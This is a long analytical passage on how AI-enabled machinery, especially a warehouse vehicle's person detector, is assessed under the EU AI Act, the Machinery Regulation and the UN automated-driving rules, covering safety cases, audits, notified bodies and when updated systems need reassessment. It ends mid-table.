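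Locherer and colleagues compared the two laws' requirements and mapped an approval route in which both laws apply directly to machinery. The amendments of July 2026 made the route outdated, but most of the comparison is still useful because the coming delegated acts for machinery must reflect the same articles of the AI Act. A provider that organises its file around the comparison now will probably have less to rewrite later.

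Their example of an indicator shows why claims need to be precise. They suggest that the provider of a person detector could treat the argument as violated if the detector misses a person in, say, five frames in a row. At 20 frames a second, five frames last a quarter of a second, in which the warehouse vehicle travels half a metre. Its safety margin is only 0.4 metres, so the threshold would have to be lower. A detector also cannot count the people it has missed, so the indicator needs a second source of information, such as the laser scanner.

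The proposal includes no worked case and no trial with a notified body, so the promised savings are untested. Locherer and colleagues admit that small companies may struggle to afford qualified tools and processes, and that monitoring depends on customers' cooperation.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The main law built on a safety case concerns road vehicles, so it does not cover the warehouse fleet. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel instruments on automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task while switched on. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model for national laws. UN Regulation No. 185 has the same technical requirements but falls under an older treaty in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The session reports in *ADS* (2026), part of the vehicle-rules tracking website GlobalAutoRegs,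 show that twelve parties voted for the global regulation, including the EU, China and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Regulation No. 185, one of the new UN rules for driverless vehicles, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object in a treaty notice of 30 July. It fails if more than a fifth of them disagree with it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. The global regulation depends on national lawmakers, and a country that decides it cannot adopt the text has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

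GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. No fixed list of tests could represent every road, and manufacturers could train their systems to pass it. The drawback is that approval depends more on judgement.

A manufacturer must first have a safety management system, which covers how it manages safety during development, production and use on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this system is subject to audit. Under proposed guidance, the approval authority would verify that the company's safety policy sets out its principles, recognises the risks of automated driving, assigns responsibility, shows commitment and describes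 how staff take part in the safety culture. Such audits can gradually become document checks. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one drafting proposal would replace a sentence expecting companies to develop competence actively with a focus on whether training plans exist and are kept up.

The manufacturer must also show that its simulations, track tests and road trials are credible. A late amendment requires it to document each simulation toolchain's purpose and limits. The European Commission proposed guidance that trials should include the range of people likely to use the vehicle, not only engineers, and encouraged manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). But another Commission proposal removed the references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size in tests of how users respond when the system hands back control. A manufacturer could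 then justify its sample size in words alone, which would make a small sample easier to defend.

The safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence that the system meets the requirements and poses no unreasonable risk. It must also describe how the system responds to failures, for example by using a backup or switching functions off, and show that testing covered the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. In its proposed guidance, the Commission measures this coverage by operating environment, required driving skills, type of scenario and traffic rule, and considers none of the four enough alone. Reporting ten million test miles therefore doesn't demonstrate coverage, since the miles may all come from dry motorways. The assessor can run tests to confirm the safety case's claims, inside or outside the intended conditions.

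### The competent and careful driver

Under the regulation, an automated system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is stricter than a comparison with the average. Suppose drunk and distracted drivers cover 10% of all miles and cause 60% of crashes. The remaining drivers then cause 40% of crashes over 90% of miles, so their crash rate is 40/90, or 44% of the average. A system with 60% of the average crash rate would look much safer than human drivers as a whole but would crash more often than the careful ones.

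Manufacturers have considerable freedom in choosing the comparison. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which they explain how they apply the concept, with no single approach preferred. They could model an ideal driver, use crash data from real drivers or specify good behaviour directly. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring equivalence. The criticism is justified because two manufacturers with identical safety records could reach opposite conclusions by choosing different data. Flexibility makes sense while methods are immature, but authorities could require all manufacturers to report results against one common set of crash data.

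Other problems surfaced within months of the vote. In September, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. These systems have no separate detector or planner that a manufacturer can make smaller claims about, so the assurance case has to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle. Japan also pointed out that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident involving such a system.

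### Confirmation and paperwork

Critics object that an assurance case starts from its conclusion. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared most of the safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that it had missed serious dangers, including fuel pipes close to a hot-air duct. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems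 handed over its work with more than 40% of the hazards still marked "open". Haddon-Cave concluded that the exercise had become a matter of paperwork, and recommended shorter documents called "risk cases".

The warehouse provider could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the detector misses a volunteer in dust, and an engineer under pressure excludes the trial because the volunteer walked too slowly. The case then correctly describes 9,000 trials without a miss. An assessor can catch the exclusion by comparing the trial log with the camera's recordings, which would show 9,001 trials.

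Supporters of assurance cases have responded by building doubt into the method. In Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, the people writing a case record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might not hold. The 2021 version of Goal Structuring Notation has symbols for such challenges. In the warehouse case, "Reflective jackets dazzle the scanner" is a defeater for the assumption about dust. The provider can test the jackets, ban them from the aisles or record the doubt as unresolved. The list was probably written for show if every defeater has been answered and none has led to a change in the design or the tests.

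Independent challenge helps because authors find it hard to doubt their own work. Consumer Reports asked for it in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and warned that without it a safety case could become an unreviewed self-attestation. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ for signing off work that it should have questioned. The challenger therefore needs enough time and expertise to read the evidence, and the authority to delay a release.

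Authors can also state how confident they are. Suppose a reviewer gives each of the six lowest claims in the warehouse case a 95% chance of being true. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or 74%. Even if the doubts are related, the chance is at least 70%, because six doubts of 5% add up to at most 30%. A case can therefore leave considerable doubt about the whole even when every part looks strong. The result is no more reliable than the 95% figures, though, and those are opinions. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined a dozen proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that the methods could give implausible results. It is more useful to record which claim the reviewer doubts most and what evidence would settle it. In the warehouse case, the reviewer doubts Claim 4 most, and watching supervisors restart vehicles for a few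 weeks would help settle it.

### Whether assurance cases improve safety

There is little direct evidence that assurance cases improve safety. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore. Major oil and gas leaks became rarer in later decades, but Britain had also changed the regulator, and companies had replaced equipment and working practices. We cannot separate the effect of the written cases from the effects of these other changes.

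In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed practitioners about the claimed benefits of assurance cases. Much of the support they found came from experience and opinion rather than measured accident rates. Studies of finished cases are less encouraging. In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues examined three real safety arguments and found faulty reasoning in all of them, including conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

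These findings support using an assurance case to expose gaps, but not accepting more risk because a case exists. The provider could also test how well its own reviewers read the case by planting a few errors in a copy, such as a trial log for the wrong software version or a brake test with no load, and counting how many they find.

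## Carrying out the assessment

The warehouse provider now hands its safety case and supporting records to an assessor, who must check them against the vehicles that customers will receive. The assessor may be the provider itself, under the procedure that Annex VI of the AI Act calls internal control, or a notified body, under Annex VII.

Machinery law covers the vehicle, so neither annex applies to it directly. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains that a maker should therefore not have to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under another. The annexes are still a good guide for the vehicle's assessor, because the coming AI requirements for machinery must reflect those in the Act.

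### Internal control and outside assessment

A guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through both procedures step by step.

| Step | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Application | None | Provider applies to one body and submits its documentation |
| Quality system | Provider verifies that it meets Article 17 | Body assesses it and gives a reasoned decision |
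| Technical documentation | Provider examines it against the Act's requirements | Body examines it, with access to the data sets where relevant |
| Tests | Provider decides which it needs | Body can demand more tests or run its own |
| Development and monitoring | Provider verifies that they match the documentation | Body visits the premises and audits the quality system |
| Result | Provider signs a declaration | Body issues a certificate or refuses with reasons; with a certificate, the provider signs a declaration |
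| Afterwards | No repeat audit of the quality system | Periodic audits, with further tests if needed |

Internal control is weakest at the final step, because AESIA treats the assessment as passed once the provider has carried out its checks, without a separate decision on the results. A careful provider will write down in advance which results would count as a failure, and give someone outside the development team the power to stop the release.

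Jacobs and colleagues argue that a learned component needs an assessment of both the product and the organisation. The Commission's proposed amendments would have let some Section A products pass on a quality audit alone. The final law requires the audit and keeps the rules on examining documentation, data and tests.

Machinery law has no equivalent rule yet. A provider that needs a notified body can choose between a type examination, in which the body examines the design and a specimen vehicle, and full quality assurance, which focuses on the provider's quality system. If the warehouse provider chooses a type examination, it should also commission an audit of its data and retraining procedures.

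### The application and the quality system

An Annex VII application includes the quality system's documentation, a list of the AI systems it covers and the technical documentation for each. AESIA reports that notified bodies often turn applications away at this stage because they can already see that the product will not pass. For the warehouse vehicle, the assessor should first ask which software version the application covers. "The current release" is a poor answer because it may change before the assessment ends.

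Article 17 lists 13 elements that a quality system must contain, from data management to incident reporting. An assessor can learn more about what staff do by following one real change through the records, such as the move from version 3.2 of the detector to version 3.3, than by reading 13 procedures. The assessor can ask who requested the change, which images the team added, which tests the new version failed at first, and who approved it. If the approval is dated after the installation on customers' vehicles, staff did not follow the procedure.

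### Documentation and data

The assessor then has to turn the law's general wording into specific checks, which is a common difficulty. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review by Kosenkov and colleagues of research on regulatory compliance in software, in which 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge named the abstractness of regulations. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) offers a partial remedy by matching each requirement with a way to verify it. For the documentation, these methods include tracing the design to risks and requirements, and recording the data's origin and limitations.

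Applied to the warehouse file, that leads to questions like these:

| Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which test covers each hazard? | A thick test report with no entry for loads that slide off the pallet | Each hazard number leads to a test, a version and a result |
| Where do the test images come from? | 40,000 images from one warehouse | Several warehouses, some of which supplied no training images |
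| How did labellers mark people who were half hidden? | "A qualified supplier did the labelling" | The written instructions, and the error rate when a second team labelled a sample |
| What happens when the light falls below 100 lux? | The manual tells the supervisor to stop the fleet | A recording of the vehicle stopping itself |
| Which trials failed? | None | A log with the video, the cause and the resulting change |

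Taking more images at one site does not make up for leaving out other sites. Suppose one warehouse in five has a polished floor whose reflections confuse the detector. A provider that tests in one warehouse has an 80% chance of missing the problem, however many images it takes there. With ten warehouses chosen at random, the chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Under Annex VII, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires it, remotely if necessary. The assessor can then search for near-identical images in the training and test sets, and relabel a sample. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 images will contain about six errors. A random sample will include few crouching or seated people, so the assessor should sample them separately.

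### Further tests and access to the model

A notified body that finds the evidence insufficient can require more, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run suitable tests itself. These tests can be small. If the detector misses 1 crouching person in 20, there is a 95% chance that 60 trials with crouching volunteers will include at least one miss. Sixty trials without a miss would fall far short of proving that the detector meets its safety target, but a test of this size can reveal a serious mistake in the provider's account within a day or two.

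Under Annex VII, the body may access the trained model, including its weights, only as a last resort. It must first exhaust the other reasonable ways of checking conformity and then make a reasoned request, and trade secret law still applies. The assessor can answer most questions about the warehouse detector without the weights, by feeding it chosen images and observing the results. The weights matter more when the assessor wants to search for small changes to an image that make the detector miss a person, because software can find such changes far faster with access to them. An assessor who expects to need the weights should record what the other tests failed to settle.

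### Findings, decision and CE marking

A useful finding includes the requirement, the evidence and the gap between them. For example, a finding might read, "The operating conditions cover any dry indoor warehouse, but all test images come from one site." The provider can then test at other sites, or the notified body can limit the certificate to that site, because an Annex VII certificate may include conditions.

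If the system conforms, the body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the conclusions of the assessment. Otherwise the body must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. AESIA adds that a provider can appeal, but can submit a new application only after changing the system or its documentation. An assessor who receives a second application should therefore ask what changed in the vehicle, because the fault is probably still there if the provider has only reworded the hazard analysis.

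The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, two letters indicating that a product meets EU law. Under the AI Act, if a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters, so a buyer can tell an outside assessment from internal control. AESIA calls the marking an indicator of conformity, not proof of it. Jacobs and colleagues warn that it also does not protect a provider from product liability claims.

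### A self-certification carried through to the end

Few published studies follow an AI assessment from start to finish. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) does this for software that recognises emotions in faces. The software came from RIOT, an art installation in which the course of a film changes with the viewer's expression. The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire on six aspects of trustworthiness. They assessed only reliability and fairness, and left out other aspects of similar risk for lack of time.

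In an earlier attempt, the researchers found faults but could not correct them because the original software was no longer maintained. This time they rebuilt the network to match the old one as closely as the documentation allowed, then assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

| | Baseline | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Original images | 20,940 | 23,630 |
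| Accuracy across four emotions | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The original software's documentation reported accuracy, which looked tolerable, but testing showed that the baseline spread its confidence almost evenly over the four emotions, at about 25% each. The images also lacked the information on age, sex and race needed to answer the catalogue's fairness questions. The researchers added it with the help of an automatic labelling tool, whose errors could distort the fairness results.

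The improved version passed on both aspects, but some of the reasons are weak. The 14-point gain in accuracy is not a like-for-like comparison because the two figures come from different sets of images. Confidence is only useful if it matches accuracy, and the improved version's confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy. If this confidence figure is an average over all answers, the system has gone from underconfident to overconfident, which would be the more dangerous fault in a person detector. Accuracy on blurred images was 54.89%, below the study's minimum of 60%, but the researchers accepted this because an operator can control blur.

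The fairness result needs the same caution. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points. Accuracy was 45.61% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger groups. The researchers found no further images of older people and noted that this age group was not the installation's main audience. An outside assessor might also have accepted that reason, but could have stated the age limit in the certificate.

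Autischer and colleagues state that their exercise does not establish legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, most of the standards the Act relies on did not yet exist, and completing a questionnaire is not one of the Act's procedures. A provider would also need a quality system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring after sale. It would have to check that the use was lawful, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. Emotion recognition also falls under the biometrics heading of Annex III, so until the standards exist, a provider must go to a notified body.

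The study is good evidence that an assessment can improve a product when the assessors are free to change it. It provides less evidence about how well the catalogue would work for an outsider, since the same people built the system, tested it and judged the results.

### Separating an audit result from a diagnosis

An audit of an organisation can list many satisfied requirements without showing which part of the product needs attention. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to add that information to an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

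In Stage A, the assessor answers 159 questions, one for each separate requirement identified in the standard. Fixed rules turn the answers into findings, such as conformity, minor nonconformity or major nonconformity. Stage B leaves the finding unchanged and adds a diagnosis. It records whether the practice concerns governance or one of seven layers of the system, such as perception, control or human supervision. It also scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five scales, sets a target based on the risk, and recommends an action.

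Surve and colleagues tried the method on Meridian Robotics, an invented company with a fleet of mobile robots. Its documents described a sound emergency stop and validated stopping distances, but nobody monitored the learned model in service, and the management system left out the network that carried stop commands. Of the 159 findings, 143 were conforming, eight were minor nonconformities, seven were major ones, and one was an opportunity for improvement. Only 49 of the 143 conforming practices (34%) reached the "high assurance" category, which required an average of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination between layers. Under other criteria for the category, the share ranged from 22% to 46%.

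These percentages don't describe real companies, because the researchers wrote the documents themselves. The example does show why an assessor should not report a conformity rate. A figure like "90% conforming" can sound reassuring even when there is an unresolved major nonconformity, and in an ordinary management-system audit just one of these is enough to hold back the certificate. The diagnosis is based on management records and can help decide where to send the testers, but it does not measure how the robots behave.

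The researchers then applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over as programmed while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Remote staff could not intervene in time, and investigators later criticised how Cruise had reported the accident.

Using the public record, Surve and colleagues could answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. Two of the major ones concerned the company's communication and the taxi's behaviour after the collision. An ordinary audit would give both the same grade, but Stage B assigned the first to governance and the second to the control software, with different remedies. The remedies for the control software included validating its logic and having the taxi stay still.

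This shows that the method can sort the known problems of one accident by where they arose, but not that an audit before the accident would have found them. The researchers used the same reports to score the company and to judge whether the scores made sense, and accident reports concentrate on failures. The 108 unanswered questions were unanswered because the public record lacked the information, so they are not evidence of failures by Cruise.

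### Time, cost and disagreement

Medical devices are the best guide to how long an outside assessment takes. In Spain the average has been 6 to 12 months from application to approval, according to AESIA, and assessments under the newer device law are reaching 18 months. If machinery takes as long, a warehouse provider that applied in December 2026 would get its certificate between June 2027 and June 2028. Under the broad reading of "self-evolving", the provider could not lawfully sell new vehicles from 20 January 2027 until it had the certificate.

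Cost estimates are older and less certain. For a high-risk system worth about €170,000, the impact assessment for the Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality system would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up. The verification figure looks low for a product that needs physical trials. Repeating the warehouse vehicle's 4,500 trials takes 150 hours, so the trials alone would cost €15,000 with one tester at an assumed €100 an hour. However, the Act requires notified bodies to reduce their fees for small companies.

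Two competent assessors may also disagree. Surve and colleagues' software always gives the same result for the same scores, but they have not tested whether different assessors would choose the same scores. A one-point difference in a single score can change the category. If one assessor scores a practice 2 for monitoring, 2 for improvement and 1 for coordination, the average is 1.67 and the category is "medium". If another assessor gives 1 for monitoring and the same scores for the rest, the average is 1.33 and the category is "low".

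Evidence from another field suggests such differences are common. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories and found that the number of violations reported varied with the auditors' training, experience and earlier dealings with the supplier. According to the German technical association VDE, the draft standard prEN 18285 should make AI assessments more consistent by specifying the phases and the type of evidence for each requirement. Until the standard is ready, a notified body can have two assessors score the same part of a file separately and discuss every difference before either sees the rest.

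### Common failures

Some assessors check only that documents exist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) includes headings on whether a risk management system is in place and whether the provider has drawn up technical documentation. These are sensible opening questions, but a hurried assessor can answer yes to both without reading the documents. If the assessor's report lists titles and dates but mentions no number the assessor recalculated or trial the assessor watched, the assessor probably did not examine the content.

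Another failure is to assess a version that differs from the one customers receive, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis for the FAA said MCAS could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, and some FAA engineers did not know. In the warehouse, comparing the detector's weights would not catch every such change. If an engineer raises the confidence the detector needs before it reports a person, the vehicle misses more people even though the weights stay the same. The assessor should therefore record both the settings and the weights on the day of each test, and compare them with those of a vehicle taken from the delivery line.

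The hardest mistake to notice is accepting the provider's own list of hazards. An assessor can confirm that every hazard on the list has a test and still miss hazards the provider never thought of. It helps to spend a day in a working warehouse and read the accident records for ordinary trucks, then write an independent list before opening the provider's.

Comparing the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many causes both have missed. Suppose the provider lists 40 causes of collisions, the assessor lists 20, and 16 appear on both. The assessor has found 16 of the provider's 40, or 40%. If the assessor has also found 40% of all causes, the total is 20 / 0.4 = 50. The two lists together contain 44, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because some causes are hard for anyone to think of.

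The Cruise accident suggests one cause to look for. Under the provider's rules, a vehicle that has braked for a person may move again once the detector and the scanner have both shown a clear path for 3 seconds. If a worker trapped under the chassis were out of view of both, the vehicle could start moving with the worker still underneath. The tests in the file could all pass without revealing this problem, because each one begins with a person standing or crouching in front of the vehicle. The assessor should require the vehicle to stay still after any contact until someone has looked underneath it.

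## Deciding when a changed product needs reassessment

Suppose the provider adds that rule, passes the assessment and starts delivering vehicles with version 3.3 of the detector. Its engineers retrain the detector every month, so within weeks they have a version 3.4 that no assessor has seen. Someone has to decide whether the old certificate still covers a vehicle with the new version. Requiring a new assessment for every update would keep known faults in service while customers wait for fixes, but without any reassessment the certificate would soon describe software that is no longer in use.

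### Who changes the product

A product with a learned component can change in four ways, and whoever makes the change often doesn't have the evidence that the change undermines.

| Source of the change | In the warehouse | How it goes wrong | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains or edits the product | Version 3.4 learns from last month's images | It misses people whom version 3.3 found | An old test fails on the new version |
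| A supplier replaces an underlying model | The base network's maker ships a new one under the same name | The provider builds on it without noticing | The file's digital fingerprint differs from the assessed one |
| The product learns in use | Each vehicle adjusts its own weights after every shift | No fixed version exists for anyone to test | Two vehicles give different answers to the same image |
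| The user alters the product or its purpose | The operator raises the top speed to 2.5 metres per second | The provider's evidence no longer applies | The vehicle's logs contain speeds above the assessed limit |

The operator can make the vehicle dangerous without changing the detector. At 2.5 metres per second, the vehicle travels 0.75 metres before the brakes engage and another 2.5² / (2 × 2) = 1.56 metres while braking. It therefore needs about 2.3 metres to stop, but the detector only has to report people at 2 metres.

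In an example from Schnurr (2026), *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a retailer buys software that its vendor had assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the department only extends the software to all advertised jobs, or only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a menu that the vendor provided.

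Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the retailer could be responsible for a full conformity assessment without realising it. Schnurr also finds that the Act does not directly require a user to tell the original provider about a modification. The warehouse provider should therefore require this in its sales contracts and lock the speed setting.

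A change to one product can also cause harm through another product that uses its output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system on the ward uses that estimate to set its alarms, with tighter limits for high-risk patients. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer data, as its change plan allows, which makes the system more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores no longer mean what they did when the ward system was tested, so it may raise the alarm too late. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification on its own. The hospital would find the problem only by testing the two together after each update.

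### The EU test, clause by clause

The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes made to a system after the provider has placed it on the market or put it into service. Retraining before then never counts. Changes in the system's surroundings don't count either. New lighting in a warehouse may make a detector perform worse, but this is drift, which has to be dealt with through monitoring.

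The next clause limits the definition to changes "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The provider can therefore choose how much to plan for. A broad plan avoids reassessments later, but the provider has to produce the evidence for it at the start. If the recruitment vendor wants to cover all job roles, it has to test the software on all of them.

An unplanned change is substantial if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The Act's word is "affected", which could cover changes that leave the system compliant. If an unplanned retraining makes the detector slightly worse but keeps it within its permitted miss rate, a provider could argue that compliance is unaffected because the vehicle still complies. An authority could answer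 that compliance was based on tests of the old weights. The authority has the better argument until the provider has tested the new ones.

The other condition is a change to the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. Schnurr thinks a move from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial, but sees no clear threshold for when widening the purpose within the same listed use becomes substantial.

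Under the European Commission's text of Article 43, a substantially modified AI system needs a new assessment even if it stays with its present user. *Recital 128*, in the preamble, treats the modified system as a new one. It also sets a lower threshold than the definition of substantial modification, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of operating system as an example. Read literally, this could force a provider to choose between a security upgrade and its certificate. However, the preamble does not bind in the way the articles do, and the Commission's general guide to product law, the Blue Guide, treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

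Whether a changed product is reassessed also depends on who decides. Under Annex VII, the provider must report any change that could affect the product's compliance or intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides alone and has an incentive to classify its own updates as minor. An assessor can check for this bias by reading the provider's recorded decisions. If the provider judged no update in two years to be even close to needing reassessment, it probably wasn't looking for such changes.

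The warehouse vehicle falls under the Machinery Regulation, whose definition is narrower. An unplanned change counts only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and addressing that requires either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. Retraining that doubles the number of people the vehicle fails to detect might not meet this definition if nobody adds a guard in response. Even then, the vehicle must be safe, and a provider that holds a type-examination certificate must tell the notified body about modifications that may affect conformity.

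### Changes determined in advance

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The preamble describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so the exemption does not fit a detector that engineers retrain in an office and then send to the vehicles. A provider that retrains such a detector monthly has to rely on the Act's clause about foreseen or planned changes instead.

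Under both routes, mentioning a possible change is not enough. The preamble exempts only changes that the provider has determined and that the assessment has covered. A sentence such as "The model may be updated to improve performance" is too vague to assess because it fits any change. A usable entry states what may change, by how much, and which test each new version has to pass.

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it was still preparing in June 2026. Schnurr recommends that they include criteria, a list of the layers at which changes occur (model, surrounding software, safeguards, human oversight) and examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. He wants routine updates not to count. Technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, and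 they would benefit from that reading. But to prevent abuse, he also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification.

The nearest existing guidance concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which has a similar definition. The European Commission published the guidance in July 2026 with 67 practical examples, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The question in an earlier draft was whether an update opens new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely or more severe. The warehouse provider can similarly ask whether the new version creates a hazard missing from the analysis or makes a listed one more likely.

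### The American plan for medical devices

The United States has specified in more detail what a plan should contain. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a medical device together with a "predetermined change control plan". A maker that follows its plan does not have to apply again for each update. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts.

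In the description of modifications, the maker lists the specific changes it intends and states whether they will reach all devices or only some sites, and whether people or software will install them. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. For software that looks for pneumonia on X-rays, the maker might plan to retrain on images from more hospitals and to accept images from another brand of scanner. The maker would then have to consider in the impact assessment whether retraining for the new scanner makes the software worse on images from the old one.

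A plan may not change the device's intended use. A device cleared as substantially equivalent to an earlier one must remain so after every change. The FDA also expects a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. If a new version fails the protocol, the maker cannot release it under the plan, and generally needs the FDA's agreement to relax a pass mark. A competitor showing equivalence must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one released under the plan.

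By mid-2025, only a small minority of the more than 1,200 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had an authorised plan of this kind. The guidance suggests three main uses for these plans: improving measured performance through retraining, accepting inputs from additional equipment, and making limited extensions, such as tuning for a particular group of patients. The number of authorised plans is little help in judging whether they work. That requires knowing how many updates makers have released under them and how many candidate versions failed, and makers do not have to publish either figure.

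One clear advantage of the American plan over its European counterpart is that the FDA reads it before the first update. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, a provider can write, assess and apply its own plan without anyone outside the company seeing it.

### When a system remains the same

Both regimes compare a changed product with the version that was assessed. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) argues that the AI Act therefore relies on an unstated idea of what makes an updated system the same system as before. Ferrario adds that providers and authorities now have to answer this question, with money and liability at stake.

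His main example is software that sorts patients in a hospital's emergency department into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease affects mostly older people, so the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the software overnight for about a month. The provider also adds constraints to reduce unfairness by age, and explanations such as "this patient would have had high priority if ten years older". Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider does not oversee.

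Clinicians then notice that the explanations have become almost the same for different patients, which makes them useless in conversations with families. The provider insists that this is still the system it certified. Many clinicians think it is a different one and want a full reassessment. Twelve healthcare institutions in the country have licences for the system.

To settle such disputes, Ferrario adapts a theory by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who identify an artefact by its function and by the setting that determines what counts as working properly. For AI systems, he describes that setting with a "trustworthiness profile", a documented list of commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation. A "trustworthiness level" summarises how well the system meets those commitments at a given time. A system remains the same between two dates only if its function, profile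 and level are the same on both.

The provider added fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation to the triage software. Both changes altered its profile, so by this criterion it was no longer the certified system, unless the provider had planned for them. Ferrario is inconsistent about the software's accuracy, first calling it stable and later treating it as having dropped, but the conclusion is the same in either case.

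If version 3.4 of the warehouse detector misses 4.3 people in 10,000 where version 3.3 missed 5, and nothing else differs, then under a strict reading of the criterion the level has changed, and version 3.4 is a new system that needs a new assessment. That reading would penalise the provider for every improvement. Ferrario avoids this by dividing levels into broad bands, such as high, medium and low, and ignoring changes within a band. Both versions would probably fall in the same band and count as one system. But a gain large enough to move the detector up a band would make it a new system, just as a drop to a lower band would, although Ferrario gives an example only of a loss.

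The bands have an advantage that Ferrario doesn't draw out. Their edges are fixed, so a provider cannot reach a much worse product through a series of steps that each look negligible. The weakness is the single summary figure. Suppose 98% of the people the vehicles meet are standing or walking and 2% are crouching:

| | Standing or walking | Crouching | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.3 misses, per 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
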